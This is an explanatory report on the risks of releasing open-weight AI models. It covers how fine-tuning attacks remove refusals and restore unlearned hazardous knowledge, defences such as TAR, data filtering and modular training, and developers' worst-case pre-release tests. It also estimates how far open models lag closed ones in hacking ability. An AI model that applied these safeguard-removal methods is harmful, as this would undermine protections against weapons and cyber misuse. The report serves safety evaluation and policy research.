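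Unlearned knowledge can also return by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

Researchers often measure a safeguard's resistance to removal in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model reads a small batch of text. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Stephen Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps.

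### Training a model against simulated attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make unlearning last. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that has already undergone unlearning and repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much use the copy would now be to the attacker.
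3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would produce a less useful copy.
4. In the same adjustment, preserve the original's performance on ordinary text.

The training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

λ₁ × L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L₁ is high when the attacked copy has regained hazardous knowledge, and L₂ is high when the original has lost ordinary ability. The two λs set how much each penalty counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues counted the first penalty four times as much as the second.

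The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. Rewarding the model for making the attacker's predictions wrong hindered the attacker for a few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its guesses over many possible words, eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

The table shows WMDP scores before the attacks and the average afterwards, in per cent. The last column gives the fall in general knowledge, in percentage points.

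| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after | TAR, before → after | General knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 12.6 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 7.5 |

These results looked like a breakthrough, although the model lost a large amount of general knowledge. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent on a model with ordinary refusal training.

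### Why early tests overstated durability

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated three of these attacks on the TAR model that Tamirisa's team had released. In the original tests, two of the three had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random element in the training. The best run of each attack restored the score to more than 60 per cent, close to that of the unprotected model.

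They found the same problem with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's processing of harmful requests towards noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. In some of the repeated runs, however, the protected model became almost as harmful as an unprotected one. An average can hide this weakness, since an attacker needs only one success and can easily try again.

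Even the wording around a question affected the results. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the biology questions in the standard format, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format, it scored above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning, so it still had knowledge that the standard test had missed.

A second version fixed that flaw but often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 per cent for the original Llama model. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier refusals.

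Qi and colleagues want developers to specify which attacks a safeguard can withstand, as the makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15, for example, can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They did not conclude that such defences are useless. Tamirisa's team seems to have accepted part of the criticism. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps, whereas a later version of the TAR paper, which cites their work, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

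Later defences have had similar trouble. Most assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past them without fine-tuning. Simpler, well-known methods raised the attack success rate from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves have easier ways to manipulate it.

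### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering keeps selected knowledge out of a model's training data, so it doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch.

The researchers first searched the training text for a list of terms associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. In a more selective version, used for the final part of the training, a small AI model checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. This second check used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the main model.

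The filtered models did no better than chance on a hard version of the WMDP biology test that presented the possible answers separately. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology papers. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring back the hazardous knowledge either.

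This is the strongest published evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of the weights, but the attack was small by the standards of AI training. It took about 17 hours on two specialised chips and used roughly 0.06 per cent as much text as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

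They think the harder part would be finding the right text. Building the WMDP questions and the related collections of documents cost more than $200,000, and those materials are fairly harmless. A collection that taught someone to make a weapon might take rarer expertise to build. Nobody has measured how much effort building one would take or how well it would work.

That obstacle could stop an amateur working alone but would do less to stop a government or a well-funded group, which could then share its version. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that a bad actor may have an AI model to help with the engineering. As these models improve, the same safeguard may become easier to defeat.

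O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had an AI model rewrite scientific documents with errors and mixed the altered versions into the training text. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on a multiple-choice test.

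### What filtering cannot remove

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

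The marginal risk is low if a person could find and understand the same paper without help. But many AI systems can now search the web, read what they find and combine it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than beginners, so a model that lacks background knowledge may also search badly. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this in large models. If so, filtering would still reduce the danger from a model with internet access.

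Filtering is harder to apply to hacking. A developer can identify and leave out papers about altering viruses with little effect on most users. But hacking draws on general programming skill, so removing everything that teaches it would ruin the model's ability to program. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous skill so closely tied to a useful one. This is especially important because the risk of cyberattacks is one of the two main reasons for withholding weights.

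Filtering also does little to change a model's general behaviour. A model needs precise facts to explain how to modify a virus, but hardly any to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's model, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that it did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for knowledge from a small part of the training text, but not for behaviour a model can learn from any part of it.

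The method may not transfer easily to the strongest models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had about one-sixtieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, were weaker than other models of their size, and had no training as chat assistants. Larger models may learn more from each hazardous document the filter misses, or work out missing facts from harmless documents. Casper and colleagues also cite *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's test of its gpt-oss models, in which one form of filtering was ineffective.

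### Putting hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but each additional version of a leading model would be extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a way to get several versions from one round of training. Most of them work at AE Studio, and they collaborated with researchers at Anthropic.

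Their method, called GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a model, with one set for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, but the general part of the model, or core, learns from it only some of the time. When the model trains on ordinary text, the core always learns, and the training process sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

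The output of a layer is the sum of its active parts:

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A developer could in principle publish only the core and keep the full model on its own servers for approved laboratories. Deleting a module before release is safer than switching it off, because nobody can switch a deleted module back on.

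Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering by scoring each restricted model on how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same level of skill. A score of 1 means the restricted model is as good as a fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training.

The first experiment with GRAM used children's stories on 48 topics and a tiny model with 26 million weights. With the right module on, GRAM scored 0.95 on the chosen topics, and separate models trained on filtered text scored 0.96. With the modules off, GRAM did about as poorly on those topics as the filtered models did. On stories about a deadline, for example, GRAM scored 0.61 and a filtered model scored 0.65.

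The second experiment used a model with 800 million weights and real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again came close to matching filtering. One training run produced five versions of the model, using a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. When Roland and colleagues removed the subject labels from half the text in a separate test, GRAM isolated the hazardous subjects better than filtering did. This is useful because developers rarely have perfect labels.

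GRAM's resistance to tampering is much less certain. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens of text, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. However, Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited attacker and expect more training to recover some of the knowledge. The core may be a weak point, because it learned from about half the hazardous batches in the second experiment.

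They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unrestricted model of the same size once they removed its virology module. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms. Someone planning an attack cares about absolute ability, so a large model without its virology module could still be more dangerous than a small unrestricted one.

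Anthropic calls the results preliminary and is not sure it will ever use GRAM in its products. Researchers still have to work out how to turn such a model into a chat assistant. They also need a harder test for cybersecurity, because this one measured how well the models predicted the text of research papers, not whether a model without the module could still break into a computer with its general programming skill.

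### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, the first of which is how well filtering training data works against different kinds of harm. Developers seldom publish enough detail to explain why one filter succeeded and another failed. A failure may also show up only at the end of a long and expensive training run, and fixing it could mean starting again.

For safeguards added after the main training, outside testers have confirmed resistance to no more than several hundred steps of further training, although developers often claim thousands. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or building in resistance from the start. They also say that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove fully with later training. No existing safeguard reliably stops a tampered model from using hazardous information that someone gives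 it.

No standard test covers all the ways an attacker can combine fine-tuning with other changes, such as merging two models or deleting some of the weights. Researchers don't yet know which attacks they must try. Sites that host models face the same problem on a larger scale, because they would need to check thousands of altered versions.

Some of the problems concern ways to release a model partially. A developer could release most of the layers and keep the rest on its own servers, but users would have to contact the server repeatedly for each answer, and attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions. It could lock the model to certified hardware, but few people have such hardware. It could also encrypt the weights so that a computer can run the model without revealing them, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than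 leading models have.

To help trace a model after release, a developer can hide an identifying mark in its weights. Researchers can also sometimes tell whether one model descends from another. These methods might show where a dangerous model has spread, but it is difficult to make a mark that is both hard to notice and hard to remove.

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make tampering too much trouble. They say it is not yet clear whether even that is possible. Until someone shows that it is, a developer considering publishing a model has to find out what a skilled person could do with it after removing its safeguards.

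## Pre-release tests of what a misuser could do with the weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run a worst-case test, in which it removes the model's refusals, trains it on dangerous tasks and measures how capable it becomes. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Thinking Machines ran the same kind of fine-tuning study on Inkling in 2026. Few other developers have reported such a test. These tests are good for ranking models but are a poor guide to how much harm people would do with them.

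### Why the altered model needs testing

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested the version they intend to publish and reported how often it refuses dangerous requests. Such a test covers only misuse of the unmodified model. One of OpenAI's biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat. The released gpt-oss model scores zero on it because it refuses to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above OpenAI's benchmark for human experts.

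In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe two ways a misuser can alter a published model. One is to train it to stop refusing, which uncovers abilities it already has. The other is to train it in a dangerous subject, which may add new abilities. People can also do the second by accident while improving a model for ordinary science or security work.

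Because a developer cannot recall published weights, testers also have to allow for methods people discover later. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can make a model much more capable than advertised, and that researchers understand this effect poorly for open-weight models.

The same test would be useful for closed-weight models because someone might steal their weights. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models' risks by not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task. According to the essay, only OpenAI has committed to such tests, and there is limited evidence that it has followed through. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the most detailed public example.

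### OpenAI's gpt-oss

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two models OpenAI published as customisable and suited to work with tools such as web search. The worst-case tests covered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. They gave this hypothetical attacker OpenAI's best training methods.

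They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing the model's general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

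OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The company had already judged o3, a closed-weight model, to be below that level. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below that level too. Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

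| Biology test | What it measures | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
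| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining what went wrong in 52 procedures that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

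Training the model to hack achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, then tested it on harder, professional-level challenges it had not seen. Its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, every model failed completely unless it received hints.

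The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. Most of its failures came from general faults, such as misusing tools, managing time badly and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching published code for flaws, but would risk discovery by making them on a live system.

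OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible, and it released them. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three rival models, which would probably have improved too, so the comparison overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

Other weaknesses in the tests could have made the model seem less dangerous than it is. The training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with simple tools, whereas other researchers have had better results by dividing an attack among several AI agents. Wallace and colleagues also did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. The "worst case" is the best result that one skilled team achieved, and someone else might do better.

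### Thinking Machines' Inkling

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, published the weights of Inkling on July 15, 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company would publish a smaller version, Inkling-Small, after testing it. By the end of the month, it had released both and explained its decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

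Its own tests covered what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered other harmful requests, including tasks in which the model used software tools. A third set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Both models did about the same as other open-weight models on all of these tests.

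Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI tested the model's abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the dangers that most proposals to withhold weights are about.

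Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities. This test is especially relevant to Inkling, which is mainly meant for customisation. Willison quotes the company as saying that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed, but is a good base for fine-tuning on its Tinker service. Because Inkling was behind the leading models, the company mainly assessed whether releasing it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely.

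The company considered that comparison insufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. OpenAI's analysis lacked this step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only test scores, although two models with equal scores may differ in how easily people can run or fine-tune them. If two models have the same ability, more people can use the one that runs on a single computer than the one that needs a rack of expensive chips.

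### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce its model's dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, is Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. A model that programs this well is likely to be useful for hacking too.

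AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

If the score is the share of tasks completed, the measures doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still completed about four tasks in five. It also did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot limited the increase in hacking ability but did not prevent it. This may be partly because K3.1 Pro started from K3, and filtering the data for later training cannot remove what K3 had already learned.

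The 81.0 per cent is the score of the model as Moonshot published it. Someone with data and computing power like Moonshot's could train it on hacking data again and might bring the score back to around the 90.5 per cent. An attacker with less of both would presumably regain less. To measure how much less, Moonshot would have to fine-tune the finished model as an outsider might and report the score at several levels of effort.

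Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until Moonshot published the weights. Even with the weights, outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the same test and the unrestricted version, but they can run their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute has since done.

### Comparing a model with what is already available

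All three developers argued partly that their model would add little to the existing danger, but they used different comparisons. Thinking Machines compared its model with existing open-weight models. OpenAI also used open-weight models and, for biology, added a version of o3 without refusals, which stood in for what someone might get by tricking the hosted model. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

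A release should be compared with what a misuser can actually obtain without it. Read literally, Moonshot's aim would let it publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed-weight one. Such a release would help misusers a great deal, because the closed model's host can refuse requests and ban customers. OpenAI's comparison with an unrestricted o3 has a milder form of the same problem. Tricking a hosted model takes effort and may fail, so few misusers would have got the hosted o3 to do everything the unrestricted version could.

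Comparing a model with open-weight models avoids that mistake, but the baseline rises with each release, and measurement error makes the rise harder to see. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their scores were uncertain by several percentage points, so they often couldn't tell whether two models differed.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 62 on a test of dangerous ability, experts consider 80 unacceptable, and the test cannot reliably detect a difference of 3 points. A developer publishes a model that scores 65 and truthfully reports no clear increase. If five more developers each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, each can truthfully report the same, but the sixth model scores 80.

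The actual releases have followed a similar pattern. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 in 2025. Thinking Machines later judged Inkling against existing open-weight models, which by then included gpt-oss and Kimi K2.5. Axios reports that the company had used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in Inkling's final phase of training. Three months later, Moonshot released a model that was better at exploiting software flaws than K3. "No worse than existing models" therefore described a higher level of ability in 2026 than in 2025, though this does not prove that any of the three decisions was wrong.

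Wallace and colleagues recognised the danger and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High level is an absolute limit, since a competitor's release does not change it. Thinking Machines would also consider how well defenders have prepared, for instance by patching their systems. On that view, a model too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough later. But the company did not set a level of danger above which it would keep a model closed even if competitors had published something similar.

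### The developer as its own judge

A fixed limit gives little reassurance if only the developer knows what it is. OpenAI asked several outside groups to review its tests, including METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reports in its model card that it adopted nine.

During the review, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An early version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and tested every model again. The correction was important because ProtocolQA was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. Much of the case for rating a model below High therefore depended on it.

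METR learned less about how OpenAI set the threshold. It asked for clear criteria and a justification for them. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement, then said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but without this information they cannot check whether OpenAI was right to put o3 below High.

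OpenAI also controlled what METR could examine and publish. It accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the final version because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

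Even so, OpenAI accepted more scrutiny than most publishers of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release as an attacker would. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four criteria for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

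Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluations, designed mainly for closed-weight models, overlook risks specific to open-weight ones. They want "proportional" evaluation, in which the depth of testing fits the model. A university that publishes a small, specialised model could hardly afford OpenAI's full procedure and probably does not need it, but neither reason excuses a company that publishes one of the world's strongest models.

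Almost anyone can afford basic tests. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer that reports only how often its model refuses has therefore skipped a cheap check that any misuser could run. Collecting good data on a dangerous subject is expensive, however, and governments could help by giving trusted testers a shared dataset.

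### Which attackers to test for

A worst-case test also depends on who the developer assumes the misuser will be. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that developers often leave these assumptions vague or unstated. Two companies can then both report that a model is safe, even though one considered a lone amateur and the other a well-funded group.

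Zhang would have developers describe the attacker by six attributes before they start testing:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the dangerous subject
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Each attribute has several levels, based where possible on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Zhang compares the method to medical trials, in which researchers publish their plan of analysis before they see the results. A developer that has published its plan in advance cannot quietly switch to assuming a weaker attacker after a worrying score.

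OpenAI's description of its attacker was better than most because it specified skill, equipment, access to data and budget. It did not say how the attackers were organised or how long they had, both of which Zhang's list requires. A group with two years could wait for better tools, try many more versions and collect data that a short project could not.

One person can alter a model and another can use it. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns help to novices, but its test assumed a skilled attacker with a large budget. METR mentions another possibility, which OpenAI's test did not cover. A biology startup might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and share the new weights, which someone else could then develop further.

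Even a well-specified test can't prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers of open-weight models face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to release them.

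### How well test scores predict harm

Written tests can overstate how much a model would help a beginner, because a beginner who is told the correct next step can still contaminate the sample. By mid-2025, o3 had beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. Yet in the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners who used leading models from the same period completed the core tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet.

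Trials with people come closer to measuring what matters, which is what someone can do with the model that they couldn't do without it. But they are slow, so developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results appear. This trial also didn't test open-weight models trained specially for biological work.

A developer that can't wait for a trial can still use tests that resemble laboratory work. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that its experts had carried out themselves, and its questions cover practical details such as how to break up a tissue sample. METR reports that o3 still scored below the expert threshold on this test. That result fits the laboratory trial better than o3's results on the other tests do, but one such case is weak evidence that the test predicts success in the laboratory.

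In cybersecurity, low test scores soon proved a poor guide to what newer models could do. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, models performed well below expert hackers and could not complete the simulated attacks without hints. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed-weight Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines cites this as a reason not to publish weights indiscriminately. The gpt-oss weights have not changed since OpenAI's test, so its results may still describe that model fairly.

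Records of misuse show what people have chosen to do, which no test can show. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards.

These records are of little use for judging the risk of biological weapons, because an image model produces the harmful material itself, whereas someone making a pathogen still needs equipment, materials and skill. The number of altered models is also a poor measure of harm, since many people who want a model without refusals don't want to hurt anyone. But the lack of a known biological attack with an open-weight model is weak evidence of safety, because biological attacks are rare anyway.

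One way to improve on this evidence is to make predictions that events could prove wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major terrorist attack using AI. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and their co-authors describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine such predictions about how the first real one may happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means.

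Anyone making a prediction of this kind has to say which dangers they think are most likely, which a score on a biology test does not show. But these predictions concern the first major attack, so most of the evidence for or against them will arrive only after the harm. Developers could make similar forecasts about smaller events that they can observe sooner. Before releasing a model, for example, a developer could predict how many weeks it will take for someone to share a version without refusals, or how far outside testers will raise the model's hacking score within six months. If a developer's forecasts kept turning out too optimistic, there would be good reason to distrust its next worst-case test.

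## How soon open-weight models reach capabilities that others withhold

Withholding a model's weights keeps its dangerous abilities out of general circulation only until someone else publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities. For hacking, that took about four to seven months in 2026. Hardly anyone has measured the delay for biology. The value of withholding depends on the danger, because a few months is long enough to fix a lot of software but far too short to develop a vaccine.

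### How to measure the gap

The usual method is to give open-weight and closed-weight models the same tests. Researchers take the score of the best open-weight model and look for the first closed-weight model that scored at least as well. The capability gap is the time between the two releases:

gap = date the open weights came out − date the first equally good closed-weight model came out

Raschka measured the gap between closed-weight and open-weight models with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed-weight Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

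The gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, then falls suddenly. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek R1, released a month later, 130 days behind.

A small difference in score can also mean a large difference in time. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, about 4 per cent below Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet it was 177 days behind on December 3. Closed-weight models improve in jumps, so an open-weight model that falls just short of one jump matches only the closed-weight models from before that jump.

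The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The gap also varies by subject. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a gap of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

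Open-weight models can lag less in hacking than in general ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged the model similar to a closed-weight model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking. The gap was therefore about six months overall and four months in hacking.

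All these calculations count only closed-weight models that the public could use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

### Estimates from 2026

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a security expert with ten years' experience. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

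On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed-weight models of four months earlier. On the simulated network, it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the short-task gap is below that range and the network gap is near its low end.

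Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used a version of the index that measures hacking ability to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the general version and averaged the gap between open and closed models over the first months of the year.

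| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Combined index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | The best since January | Combined index of general ability | 4 months on average |
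| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Combined index of general ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

Studies that measure how long a task models can complete give similar results. Mozilla used METR's data to put the general gap at about 4.4 months. In a study summarised by 4o4 AI, ten security professionals helped estimate how long hacking tasks take people, and the open-weight model GLM-5 was found to be 5.7 months behind. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for hacking, though a one-month difference between two sources means little.

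Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run than closed-weight models with the same score. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### The July test of Kimi K3

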